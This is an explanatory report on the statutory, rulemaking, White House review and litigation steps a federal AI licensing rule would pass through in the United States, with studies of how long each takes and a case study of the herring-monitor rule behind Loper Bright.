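# How long a federal AI licensing rule would take to write and defend in court in the United States

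## The steps from a statute to an enforceable rule

An AI licensing rule is a binding federal regulation that requires companies to get the government's permission before they train or release certain AI models. The United States has long used licensing in other industries. A utility needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a reactor, a radio station needs one from the Federal Communications Commission to broadcast, and a drug company needs the Food and Drug Administration's approval to sell a new medicine. In each case, Congress first passed a statute that gave the agency the power to refuse permission.

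No federal statute in force in early December 2026 expressly requires a licence to train or release an AI model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a newly introduced bill, the MONITOR Act, would require one. Six AI companies have made safety pledges to the White House, but these are voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

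A binding licensing rule would need authority from Congress and would then go through a rulemaking, White House review and, very probably, a lawsuit. The lead time is the time from the start of drafting to a final rule that is in force and has survived its first full court challenge. The law sets time periods for some parts of this process, but mostly not for the longest ones.

### Statutes, rules, orders and executive orders

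An agency has only the power over private companies that a statute, a law enacted by Congress, gives it. A rule, or regulation, is law that the agency makes under that power. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how agencies make rules and how courts review them, defines a rule as an agency statement of future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. An order is the agency's final decision in any other matter, usually one that concerns a particular party. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* places licensing under orders, so a licensing system needs both. A rule sets who must apply and what they must show, and each decision to grant, refuse or suspend a license is an order.

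The same text defines a licence to include permits, certificates, approvals, registrations and any other form of permission, so a scheme that issued "release certificates" for AI models would still be licensing.

An executive order is a presidential instruction to the executive branch. It can direct how agencies use the powers they already have, but it cannot give them a power that Congress has not granted. The nearest example is Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It tells several departments to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It also provides that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new AI models.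 This clause limits how officials may read the order, but it does not bind Congress, and a later President could drop it.

Hashim and colleagues believe the MONITOR Act's licensing scheme would in effect formalize what the administration already does. But a company that goes along with an informal approval process does so voluntarily, and the government can compel it to comply only if a statute authorizes that.

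### From authority to a published proposal

Suppose Congress passes an act telling the Commerce Department to require a licence before any company trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a count commonly used to measure the computing that goes into training. The department's lawyers start with the act's wording, because every later step refers back to it. The act may also change the procedure. The steps in the Administrative Procedure Act are only the default, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* explains, and Congress can set a deadline or waive a step.

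The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* reports that Congress has not enacted a law establishing broad authority to regulate the development or use of AI. Without a new act, the department would have to find its power in an older one. In July 2026, the office of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat, called the Commerce Department's use of an export law against two Anthropic models awkward.

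Drafting comes next, and no general law limits how long it may take. The department writes the text of the rule, a preamble that justifies it and, for a sizeable rule, an analysis of costs and benefits. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993, requires that analysis. It also sends "significant" rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews them before publication. According to the *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) from Harvard Law School's environmental and energy law programme (EELP), a rule is significant if it is likely to affect the economy by at least $100 million, conflict with another agency's actions, alter certain benefit or loan programmes, or raise novel legal or policy issues. An AI licensing rule would meet the last test even if it cost very little.

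For rules with large economic effects, Executive Order 12866 generally requires an assessment of costs, benefits and feasible alternatives. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, identifies the guidance for that assessment as Circular A-4, published in 2003. The costs of an AI licence are staff time, testing, and the revenue a company loses while it waits, which are fairly easy to estimate. The benefits are harder to estimate because they are accidents and attacks that do not happen, and there are few past events to base a number on. The order gives nobody a right to sue over a poor analysis, but the analysis becomes part of the rule's record, and a court may find the rule unreasonable if the department relies on a badly flawed analysis.

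The draft proposal then goes to OIRA. Executive Order 12866 allows 90 days for the review, or 45 if OIRA has already examined the material and the facts have not changed. The director of the White House budget office can extend the review once, by up to 30 days, and the head of the agency can ask for more time, with no stated limit. There is no minimum, so OIRA may finish in a week, and no court enforces the time limits. During the review, other departments read the draft and press for changes, and outside parties can ask for a meeting. Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA from 2007 to 2009, says these meetings generally last no more than 30 minutes and that officials will ask questions but share nothing about the rule.

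Congress could once have kept a licensing rule out of OIRA review by assigning it to an independent agency, a commission designed to operate at some distance from the President. The Congressional Research Service (2021) described such agencies as exempt, but Executive Order 14215 of February 2025 extended the review to them. A new AI commission would therefore go through the same review as the Commerce Department.

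After OIRA clears the draft, the department publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice must identify the legal authority for the rule and either give the proposed terms or describe the issues. Courts have also long expected agencies to disclose the technical data they rely on. Disclosure could be difficult for an AI licensing rule because Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities. If the department based a licensing threshold on classified results, critics could object that nobody outside government could check it.

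Publication also starts a review period under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires White House clearance before an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. A licence application would need this clearance even if fewer than ten companies train models above the threshold, because the government's regulations treat any reporting duty in a generally applicable rule as reaching ten. OIRA has 60 days from publication of the proposal to comment on the form. If it finds the department's response unreasonable, it has 60 days from publication of the final rule to disapprove the form. Clearance normally runs alongside the other steps and adds no time, but without it the department cannot penalize a company for leaving the form blank.

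### Comment, the final rule and its effective date

The APA sets no minimum number of days for public comment. Harvard EELP says comment periods usually last 30 to 90 days, and Executive Order 12866 recommends at least 60 in most cases.

Answering the comments takes longer than collecting them, and no general law sets a time limit for this step either. The department must answer only significant comments, meaning those that would give it a reason to change the rule if they were correct. One careful technical submission on how to count training operations can take more work to answer than ten thousand form letters. The department may revise the rule, but courts require the final version to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. If the proposal covered training runs above 10^26 operations and the final rule also required a licence to fine-tune a smaller model, companies could object that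 they had no warning, and the department might have to publish a new notice and take comments again. An agency regulating a fast-moving technology faces this risk because the facts can change between the proposal and the final rule.

The final draft returns to OIRA under the same 90-day limit, and the department then publishes it. The APA generally requires at least 30 days between publication and the rule taking effect. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires 60 days for a major rule, which GAO says start when Congress receives the rule or the Federal Register publishes it, whichever is later. The two delays overlap, so a major rule waits 60 days in total. Agencies published more than 27,000 rules between January 2013 and January 2025, and GAO counted 1,177 of them, about 4 percent, as major. Major rules include those that have an annual economic effect of $100 million or more and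 those that significantly harm competition or innovation. A licensing rule for frontier AI models would very likely be major.

The Congressional Review Act also lets Congress cancel the rule. Both chambers must pass a joint resolution of disapproval, which the President can veto, but for a limited period a minority in the Senate cannot block the vote by filibuster. If the resolution succeeds, the agency may not reissue the rule in substantially the same form unless a new law permits it. Rules that reach Congress near the end of a session are open to this procedure again in the next one. A new Congress and a new President could therefore cancel a licensing rule that the department finished in the last months of the previous presidency before it had been in force for long.

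If OIRA takes the full 90 days to review each of the two drafts, the comment period lasts 60 days and the rule waits another 60 days to take effect, these steps take 300 days, or about ten months. If OIRA cleared both drafts immediately, the total would be 120 days. Neither figure is a forecast, because both leave out drafting and answering comments. That work has no deadline, and the measured length of a rulemaking depends mostly on it.

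The APA lets an agency skip notice and comment for "good cause", when the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Agencies often use this exception to issue an interim final rule, which takes effect first and takes comments afterwards. A good-cause finding can also waive the 30-day and 60-day delays. GAO found that agencies issued 128 major rules without a prior proposal in the twelve years to January 2025, about one major rule in nine. Of these, 116 were interim final rules, and agencies cited good cause for 82 of them. GAO did not judge whether the agencies were right to do so, and many of the cases were due to the COVID-19 pandemic. Outside the pandemic years, agencies issued between two and ten such rules a year. A separate exception covers military and foreign affairs functions, and an agency that saw AI licensing as a matter of national security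 might be tempted to use it. Using either exception gives challengers another ground for attacking the rule.

### The lawsuit

A company that needs a licence can usually sue once the rule is final, without breaking it first. The general time limit for suits against the federal government is six years, but many regulatory statutes set a much shorter one, often 60 days, and send the case straight to a court of appeals. Congress could do the same in an AI statute, so that the first challenge would come sooner and skip the trial court.

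The APA lists the grounds on which a court can set a rule aside, which the Congressional Research Service (2021) sorts into four. One is that the agency acted beyond its statutory authority. Under Chevron deference, which began in 1984, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in its 2024 Loper Bright decision and told judges to find the best reading themselves. Under the major questions doctrine, courts also expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a novel power of vast economic and political significance. In the imagined case, the act explicitly authorizes the department to require a licence, so a challenge on this ground is weak against the rule's core. It would be stronger if the department extended the rule to cover, for example, the sale of computer chips.

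Even if Congress explicitly authorizes a rule, a court can still strike it down on other grounds. One is that the agency broke a required procedure, for instance by skipping public comment without good cause. Another is that the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", the APA's phrase for a choice that the agency did not adequately reason through. To survive that test, the department would have to show that it looked at the relevant evidence, considered the important objections and drew a rational connection between the facts and its choice. If it could not explain why it set a threshold at 10^26 operations rather than 10^27, the threshold would be vulnerable even though Congress had plainly allowed it to set one. A court can also strike down a rule that violates the Constitution. A developer might argue that publishing a model is speech and that requiring a licence to publish is a prior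 restraint under the First Amendment. If a court agreed, Congress could not save the requirement with an ordinary statute.

The company will probably ask for a stay, a court order that can suspend the finished rule until the litigation ends. When deciding whether to grant one, courts weigh the company's chance of winning, the irreparable harm it would suffer without a stay, the harm to others and the public interest.

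If the challenger wins, the usual remedy is vacatur, an order that sets the rule aside. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited injunctions that protect people outside the lawsuit, but it left open whether the APA authorizes vacatur. A court may also remand the rule, or send it back to the agency for further work, with or without vacatur. Judges tend to leave a rule in force during a remand when the agency can probably fix the fault and removing the rule would cause serious disruption. Fixing a missing explanation may take the department some months of rewriting and a second round in court. If the department lacks authority for the rule, rewriting won't help, and it has to wait for Congress.

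## How long rulemaking, White House review and lawsuits usually take

Estimates of how long an important federal rule takes range from 13 months to a little over four years. Much of the gap arises because researchers measure from different starting points, include different rules and use different kinds of average. Most estimates end when the agency publishes the final rule, so they exclude any lawsuit. A challenge that goes straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many cases against agencies, typically takes another 17 months.

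### Studies of rulemaking time

The four-year figure comes from a 2009 GAO audit. GAO randomly selected 16 major or otherwise significant rules, two from each of eight offices in four agencies, all finished between January 2006 and May 2008. It measured the time from when the agency estimated it had started work to when the final rule was published. The rules took just over four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14.

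Rules took an average of just over one year at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), just over three at the Department of Transportation, five and a half at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and seven at the Food and Drug Administration. GAO studied four rules from each agency, so the overall average depends on which agencies it chose. None of the 16 rules came from the Commerce Department, and GAO warned that the sample did not represent all agencies or all rules.

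For most of the 16 rules, writing the proposal took at least as long as all the later steps. A Food and Drug Administration rule on drug labels for physicians took 13 years in all, with nearly five of them between proposal and final rule. Complexity explained only part of the variation, since some of the smaller rules took nearly as long as the major ones or longer. Agency officials also cited shifting priorities, because staff put a rule aside when Congress gives the agency more urgent work. The start dates are also imprecise, since officials told GAO that staff had sometimes worked on an issue for years before the rulemaking officially began. One fuel-economy rule in the sample drew on work going back to the 1970s.

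Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016) covers a much larger set of rules. The consumer group, which favours stronger regulation, examined more than 20 years of the Unified Agenda, the list of rules in progress that the government normally publishes twice a year. Economically significant rules, broadly those with an annual effect of $100 million or more, took 2.4 years on average, 41 percent longer than the average for all rules. The average rose to 3.4 years for those finished in 2015 and 3.8 years for those finished in the first half of 2016. The lead researcher, Michael Tanglis, warned that if the trend continued, a President might struggle to complete such a rule within one term.

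Part of that rise may come from the political calendar. Each time the White House has changed party since 1948, agencies have issued more rules in the outgoing administration's last months, according to GAO. If an agency uses an administration's last year or two to complete old projects, the average age of the rules it finishes goes up, even if new rules are moving no more slowly than before.

Public Citizen also looked at rules that began with an advance notice, in which the agency asks for information before proposing a rule. Economically significant rules with an advance notice took 4.4 years on average, twice as long as those without one. Those that also had a full analysis of the effects on small businesses averaged 4.7 years. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* points out that agencies may issue advance notices mainly for rules that are already unusually complicated or contentious,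 so skipping the notice would not necessarily save two years. An AI licensing rule would probably be both complicated and contentious, whether or not the department issued a notice.

The 13-month figure comes from a study that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published in its magazine *Regulation* in the winter of 2015–16. It measured how long 361 major rules from 2005 to 2014, issued by 71 agencies and sub-agencies, took to go from their first listing in the Unified Agenda to final publication. The median was 401 days, or 440 days without the 22 rules that had no proposal and came out before their first listing. Of the 361 rules, 167 took less than a year and 40 took more than five years, including six that took more than ten.

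The time also depends heavily on the agency. The agency that runs Medicare took just over a year for its median rule, but much of its rulemaking is repeat work because it resets many of its payment rates every year. EPA's air office typically took two and a half years. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace hazards and expects strong resistance from industry, finished only four major rules in the period, and they took a decade on average. A first AI licensing rule would be more like the EPA and OSHA rules than an annual update of hospital payments.

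An administration can move faster when it cares about the result. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank financial reform and the Affordable Care Act in 2010, and the Cato Institute counted 61 major final rules under the two laws between the end of that year and the end of 2012. A department can therefore finish a major rule within about two years of a new statute, but we can't tell from this count how long the rules usually took, because it leaves out those still unfinished at the end of 2012.

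Recent data are thinner. FR Tracker's *Regulatory Velocity*, an online tool that matches proposals with final rules, shows an average of 206 days from proposal to final rule, and a median of 168, for 100 recently finished rules. But these are mostly small, repetitive rules. The Department of Transportation issued 46 of them, including routine safety orders for particular aircraft models. FR Tracker also gives the same totals for the last three months as for the last six, so it probably draws on a fixed batch of rules. *Rulemakers' Professional Experience and Rulemaking Efficiency in U.S. Federal Agencies* covers rulemakings from 1999 to 2023, but it measures how many proposals become final and how often agencies run into delays and withdrawals, not how long the process takes.

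### Why the estimates differ

To see how much the method matters, suppose an agency finishes five rules and abandons a sixth. The table gives the months each rule spent at each stage.

| Rule | Start of work to first listing | Listing to proposal | Proposal to final rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 9 | 21 |
| D | 6 | 14 | 12 | 32 |
| E | 15 | 60 | 28 | 103 |
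| F | – | – | – | abandoned after 70 |

The same five rules can be reported as taking nine months (the median from proposal to final rule) or 36 months (the mean from the start of work). Measured from the first listing, the median is 17 months and the mean is 30. Rule E causes most of that difference, because one very slow rule raises the mean but barely affects the median.

A small number of very slow rules can raise the mean length of rulemaking well above the median. Public Citizen and the Cato Institute both started from the Unified Agenda, but Public Citizen reported a mean of 2.4 years and Cato a median of 1.1 years. The 40 slowest of the 361 rules in the *Regulation* study took a combined total of at least 230 years. They add more than seven months to the mean, but the median would be the same even if each of them had taken twice as long.

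Most of these figures also leave out abandoned rules, because they come from lists of finished ones. In the example, counting rule F as never finished raises the median time from the start of work from 21 months to 26.5. Litigation is missing too. The *Regulation* study excluded it deliberately, on the ground that lawsuits are external to the regulatory process and unpredictable in length. Adding a 17-month lawsuit to each of the five finished rules would raise their mean from 36 months to 53.

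The lead time for an AI licensing rule runs from the start of drafting. GAO's study starts closest to that point, but its sample was very small. The larger studies start later, so they understate the time. They also describe the average major rule, and a new licensing system for a powerful industry is likely to take longer than average unless the White House or Congress pushes it.

### Whether rulemaking has slowed

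Since about 1990, many legal scholars have argued that rulemaking has "ossified". They say courts, Presidents and Congress have added so many demands since the mid-1970s that agencies take far too long to issue rules or avoid issuing them. Thomas McGarity, a law professor who set out the argument in 1992, noted that the Federal Trade Commission generally took one to two years to go from proposal to final rule when it began issuing general rules in 1962. He wrote that an average rule in the later period might take five years.

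*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) compares the rules that the Department of the Interior proposed from 1950 to 1975 with those it proposed from 1976 to 1990. In the earlier period, the department finished about 80 percent of its rules within 200 days of proposing them and about 90 percent within a year. In the later period, it finished about 40 percent within 200 days and 65 percent within a year, and took roughly two years to reach 90 percent.

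Interior's rulemaking did slow down, but Yackee and Yackee doubt that it became too slow. Fewer than one percent of the rules took five years or more, and the department issued over 50 percent more rules a year in the later period than in the earlier one. It also explained its rules better. The average final rule from the National Park Service, one of Interior's agencies, grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because the agency answered public comments in the later rules. In 1959, it typically stated in a final rule only that it had considered all relevant matters.

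*Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee 2010), an earlier study of all federal agencies from 1983 to 2006, also found little support for the ossification argument. Its results even suggested that procedural requirements may speed rules up at first, though the effect may shrink or reverse as a proposal gets older.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the slowdown is a serious problem by any reasonable standard. He proposed judging it by whether agencies meet the deadlines Congress sets, which he says they rarely do, and by what specialists in each agency's field think. Both standards have weaknesses. Agencies may miss a deadline because Congress set an impossible one, and the specialists who complain about slow rules often want those rules.

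A stronger objection is that Yackee and Yackee start measuring when the agency publishes the proposal, which they acknowledge leaves out the earlier work. If agencies responded to stricter courts by preparing more thoroughly before proposing a rule, most of the added time would go unmeasured. The 16 rules in the GAO audit suggest that the period before the proposal is often the longer one. The study also misses rules that agencies never proposed because they expected a fight. In *Ossification's Demise*, Johnson studied EPA rules from 2001 to 2005 and found that they generally became final within one and a half to two years, and that the most demanding procedures added little time. But he likewise notes that EPA might have been avoiding notice and comment for its most contentious rules.

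The cause of a delay is also hard to identify. When a rule that went through White House review takes a long time, the cause may be the review, uncertainty about the policy or a dispute inside the agency. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) argues that nobody can separate these causes by looking at one rulemaking. *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017), which analysed more than 11,000 rules from 150 bureaus, found evidence that agencies hurry to lock in a rule while the President, Congress and the courts are favourable, and otherwise wait in the hope that political conditions improve.

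For an AI licensing rule, the variation in how long rules take today matters more than the trend since the 1970s. Both sides of the dispute accept that some rules take a year and others take five or more. The research on political timing suggests that a department with a supportive White House would try to finish near the short end of that range, especially with an election approaching.

### White House review

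In recent years the average OIRA review has been shorter than the 90-day limit. It took 59 days in 2021, between 73 and 74 in 2022 and 2023, 81 in 2024 and 78 in 2025, according to *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews 2026), an annual survey from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns for less regulation. Over a longer period the average has varied much more, from 31 days in 1994 to 137 in 2013.

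Politics can lengthen a review, as the 2013 peak shows. *Maybe not surprising, but still upsetting* (Shaffer, 2013) summarizes an investigation by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. Reviews averaged 50 days from 1994 to 2011, 79 days in 2012, and 140 days in the first part of 2013. Agency employees told the investigators that some officials had worried about issuing costly or controversial rules in an election year. They also mentioned staff cuts at OIRA and its reluctance to send rules back to agencies, which requires a public explanation. In May 2013, OIRA had 51 reviews that had lasted more than a year. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Timeliness of OIRA Reviews* also found that average review times rose markedly after 2011.

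In 2025, OIRA reviewed economically significant rules faster than other rules, the opposite of what one would expect. Crews counted 449 reviews that year. The 98 of economically significant rules took 40 days on average, and the other 351 took 89. The change of President in January 2025 may explain some of the difference. According to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*, OIRA closed 100 reviews that month, none of them of economically significant rules, and about 71 seem to have ended because the agency withdrew the draft. Drafts that had waited for months before the agency withdrew them would raise the average for the other rules. The 40-day figure is a weak guide to how long review of a licensing rule would take, since it reflects how fast one administration reviewed its own priorities in one year.

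A White House memorandum of October 2025 calls for faster reviews only of rules that reduce regulation. Epstein Becker Green's *OIRA Memo on Agency Deregulation Implications for Health Care* explains that OIRA will normally take no more than 28 days to review a deregulatory action that rests on a factual record, and no more than 14 days for the repeal of a rule that is unlawful on its face. An AI licensing rule would create a new duty, so neither limit would apply. E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda* reports that agencies were missing the dates in the administration's regulatory agenda when the memorandum came out.

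The official count also starts late, when the agency formally submits the draft, though OIRA staff may get involved informally at any point before then. GAO's study of OIRA's reviews, *Rulemaking* (2003), recommended that the disclosure rules cover the informal period as well as the formal one. OIRA had not adopted the recommendation by GAO's 2009 audit. Shaffer reported in 2013 that informal reviews were becoming more common. If OIRA discusses a draft with the department for four months and then formally reviews it for 60 days, the public record will show 60 days.

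Legal Planet estimated that formal OIRA review took 3 to 9 percent of the total time for economically significant rules in five selected years between 2002 and 2012, with an average of 5.8 percent. That estimate probably counts only one review per rule. By the figures in Crews, the average review of such a rule in those years took about 46 days, which is 5.8 percent of about 2.2 years, close to the usual length of a whole rulemaking. If OIRA reviews a rule twice, as a proposal and again as a final rule, review would take roughly double that share, or about 12 percent.

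Even so, formal review is a fairly small part of the total. It also leads to more work for the agency. OIRA's review led to changes in ten of the 12 rules in the GAO audit that went through it, including changes to the regulatory text of four. The agency may then be slow to publish a cleared rule. The Cato Institute found that in some cases more than six months passed between the end of OIRA's review and publication.

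The other four rules in the audit came from the SEC, which was exempt from OIRA review at the time and was by far the fastest of the four agencies. Four rules are too few to show that the exemption explains its speed. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) has required the SEC to send its planned rules to OIRA since April 2025, so the agency's one-year average is no longer a reliable guide.

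### Time in court

Appeals from agency decisions took a median of 17.1 months in the D.C. Circuit and 13.7 months nationwide in the year to September 30, 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-4C*. The D.C. Circuit's cases typically spent seven months on written arguments, another four waiting for a hearing, and almost six between the hearing and the decision.

The national median for agency appeals was 17.5 months in the year to September 2023, according to U.S. Courts, and fell to 13.1 months in the following year's *Table B-4C* (2025). It is a poor guide to how long a lawsuit over a major rule would take because it covers every kind of agency appeal. A large share of these are immigration cases, which often depend on one person's circumstances. The Ninth Circuit on the West Coast alone decided about half of the 2025 total. The D.C. Circuit's median is more useful because that court hears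 many challenges to federal regulations, although it also includes disputes over individual orders.

Companies, states and advocacy groups often sue over the same rule, and courts then combine their cases. Of the 158 agency appeals that the D.C. Circuit disposed of on the merits in 2025, 72 ended by consolidation with another case. U.S. Courts excludes these consolidated cases from the median.

If the statute does not send challenges straight to an appeals court, the case normally starts in a district court. In the D.C. Circuit, the median time from the first filing in the lower court to the appeals court's decision was 36.1 months for all types of case, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-4*. The table below compares the two routes for several circuits.

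| Court of appeals | Agency appeals: filing to decision (months) | All cases that began in a lower court: first filing to appeals decision (months) |
|---|---|---|
| D.C. Circuit | 17.1 | 36.1 |
| Second Circuit (New York) | 21.8 | 48.9 |
| Fifth Circuit (Texas) | 8.5 | 28.5 |
| Ninth Circuit (California) | 13.8 | 32.0 |
| All circuits in the tables | 13.7 | 33.9 |

In the D.C. Circuit, the difference between the two routes is 19 months, which probably overstates the time a district court would add to a challenge to a rule. The longer figure includes ordinary civil suits, in which the parties may spend a year or more gathering evidence. In a challenge to a rule, the judge normally works from the record the agency has already compiled. But the district judge still has to receive written arguments and issue a decision before the appeal begins, so skipping the district court could save many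 months.

How long a lawsuit takes also depends on which court hears it. The median agency appeal in the Fifth Circuit took half as long as in the D.C. Circuit. If the statute allows companies to sue in more than one court, they will choose mainly based on the judges they expect. Congress can prevent this by naming a single court.

Under the federal appellate rules, a company that wants a stay must ordinarily ask the agency first. Once the company files a motion in the appeals court, the other side normally has 10 days to respond and the company then has seven days to reply, for a total of 17 days, though the court can shorten or extend both periods. The rules set no deadline for the court to rule on the motion, and the U.S. Courts figures don't show how long that typically takes because they cover only final decisions.

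Supreme Court review may add more than a year. The losing side has 90 days to ask the Court to take the case, and a justice can extend that by up to 60 days. The other side then has 30 days to respond, and often gets longer. The Court usually hears arguments between October and April and issues its last decisions by early July. Suppose the D.C. Circuit upholds a licensing rule on February 1 and the challengers file on May 2, the last of their 90 days. If the government responds in early June and the Court agrees before its summer break to hear the case, it would probably issue a decision by the following June, about 17 months after the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Court declines to hear the case, as it does with the great majority of petitions, the wait ends after about five months. These figures are estimates based on the Court's rules and calendar, not measured averages.

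### Agencies' own use of AI

AI tools can draft text and sort comments, so they could shorten the parts of a rulemaking that have no legal time limit. The studies of rulemaking time cannot show whether they have. The GAO, Public Citizen and Cato Institute studies cover only rules from 2016 or earlier, before current language models existed, and FR Tracker does not separate rules by how the agency wrote them.

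Agencies may also find it hard to show that a new tool made drafting faster if they have no record of how long it took before. When GAO asked four agencies in 2009 how much staff time their rules had taken, none could say. The Federal Aviation Administration had built a system to record how employees spent their time, but its rulemaking officials found the data unreliable.

AI could save an estimated 330 days at most on an economically significant rule that takes 2.4 years, or about 876 days, from its first listing to final publication. Two OIRA reviews at the 2025 average take 156 of those days, and a 60-day comment period brings the total to 216. The remaining 660 days go mostly to drafting, analysis, internal approval and answering comments. If AI halved that time, the rule would take 546 days, or about a year and a half. The real saving would probably be smaller, because some of the 660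 days go to negotiations between officials or waiting for a senior official to decide.

Sorting comments with software may save less time than it first appears. Agencies already group similar comments and answer each group once, as Yackee and Yackee note. Software can speed up the grouping, but most of the work would still go into the long technical submissions, because the department has to decide whether each criticism is right. If the department relied on an AI summary that missed a significant objection, a court could send the rule back, and the department could lose more time than it had saved.

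## The fishing-monitor rule and the end of Chevron deference

A lawsuit over a rule can last much longer than the D.C. Circuit's median of 17 months. In February 2020, the federal government finished a rule that required the owners of some herring boats to pay for the monitors their boats carry. More than five years later, owners were still challenging it in court. Their case led the Supreme Court to replace Chevron deference with a stricter test, which an AI licensing rule would also face.

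### Who pays for the monitor

The National Marine Fisheries Service, part of the Commerce Department, regulates ocean fishing under the Magnuson-Stevens Act of 1976. Eight regional councils write fishery management plans, which the Service turns into regulations. The act allows a plan to require that boats carry observers, who collect data on the catch. It also names three groups that must pay for their observers: foreign vessels, boats in certain quota programmes, and boats in the North Pacific, where many of the largest fishing companies work. For the two domestic groups, it caps the fees at two or three percent of the catch's value. The act has no similar provision for Atlantic herring boats, as the Supreme Court noted in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

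The Service once paid for all the observers on herring boats. In 2013, the New England council proposed that owners pay for them if federal money ran out. The council adopted the proposal in 2017, and the Service published a proposed rule in November 2018 and the final rule on February 7, 2020. The rule set a target of monitors on half of the herring trips by boats with certain permits. If the Service required a monitor but did not pay for one, the owner had to hire one. The Service estimated the cost at up to $710 a day, enough to cut an owner's annual returns by as much as 20 percent.

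Two groups of owners sued in 2020, one in Washington and one in Rhode Island. The Rhode Island group's two boats freeze fish at sea and stay out for 10 to 14 days, while most herring boats stay out for two to four. The group usually declares several kinds of fish before a trip because its boats catch whatever they find, so it could end up paying for a herring monitor on a trip that caught no herring.

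Both groups argued that Congress had not authorized the Service to charge them, and each lost in district court and again on appeal. In the D.C. Circuit, two of the three judges found the act unclear on this question and deferred to the Service's reading as reasonable. The third, Judge Walker, thought the act clearly gave the Service no power to charge herring boats, because Congress had said which boats must pay and had left them out. The First Circuit, which hears appeals from Rhode Island, relied partly on a general norm that companies bear the cost of complying with regulations. It said it was applying Chevron but did not say whether it found the act clear or only found the Service's reading permissible.

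| Date | Event | Full months since the final rule |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Service publishes the proposed rule | – |
| February 7, 2020 | Service publishes the final rule | 0 |
| June 2021 | Washington district court upholds the rule | 16 |
| September 20, 2021 | Rhode Island district court upholds it | 19 |
| August 2022 | D.C. Circuit upholds it, 2–1 | 30 |
| March 16, 2023 | First Circuit upholds it | 37 |
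| June 28, 2024 | Supreme Court overrules Chevron and vacates both appeals rulings | 52 |
| July 15, 2025 | Rhode Island district court upholds the rule again | 65 |

The rulemaking took 15 months from proposal to final rule, or about seven years from the council's first move in 2013. By March 2023, four courts had upheld the rule, and it appeared to have survived its first full challenge. Fifteen months later, the Supreme Court vacated both appeals rulings, which allowed the vessel owners to contest the agency's authority again.

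### What the Supreme Court decided

The Court agreed to hear only one question, whether to overrule or clarify Chevron. It did not decide whether the Service could charge herring boats. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the opinion for six justices, and Justice Kagan dissented, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson. (Jackson took no part in the Washington case.)

Roberts started from the text of the APA, which directs the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". The same section requires courts to defer to agencies on some findings of fact and on policy choices, which courts may set aside only if arbitrary or capricious. It sets no such standard for questions of law. Roberts inferred that Congress wanted judges to answer those questions themselves, as they generally had before 1946.

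Under Chevron, a court that found a statute unclear presumed that Congress had meant the agency to settle the matter. Roberts rejected this presumption because many ambiguities are accidents. Congress may have failed to foresee a question or to find precise words for it. In cases that involve no agency, courts work out the best reading of an unclear statute as well as they can, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that they must do the same when an agency is involved. Each statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacts it, so a court can't accept an agency's reading merely because it is reasonable.

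An agency's reading of a law can still persuade a judge, but it cannot bind one. Under a 1944 precedent, *Skidmore v. Swift*, the reading's weight depends on how thorough and well reasoned it is and whether the agency has held it consistently. Courts give particular attention to a reading that dates from about the time Congress passed the law, or that rests on facts within the agency's expertise. If the Commerce Department announced in 2027 that an old trade statute had always allowed it to license AI models, it could offer expertise, but it could not show that it had held this reading consistently or since about the time the statute passed.

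The government defended Chevron by arguing that agencies know their subjects better than judges do, that deference keeps federal law uniform, and that filling gaps in a statute is policymaking. Roberts replied that judges can learn from an agency's expertise without letting it decide the case. He also doubted that Chevron had produced much uniformity, and he saw no reason to think Congress would prefer a uniform reading to a correct one. He regarded the meaning of a statute as a legal question even when the answer greatly affects policy.

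Justice Kagan had used AI as an example to argue the opposite at the oral argument in January 2024. She asked the lawyers to imagine that Congress had passed an AI law, and to say whether it would want courts or an expert agency to deal with the gaps it could not foresee. Her challenge is fair because a statute about a fast-changing technology will have many gaps. But the decision still allows Congress to write a statute that gives an agency the authority to fill them.

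Roberts described three ways in which Congress has often done this. It can tell an agency to define a term. The law on nuclear safety, for instance, requires companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", and leaves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase by regulation. Congress can also set up a scheme and empower the agency to "fill up the details", a phrase from an 1825 case. Or it can use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", as when it told the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate power plants if the agency finds regulation "appropriate and necessary".

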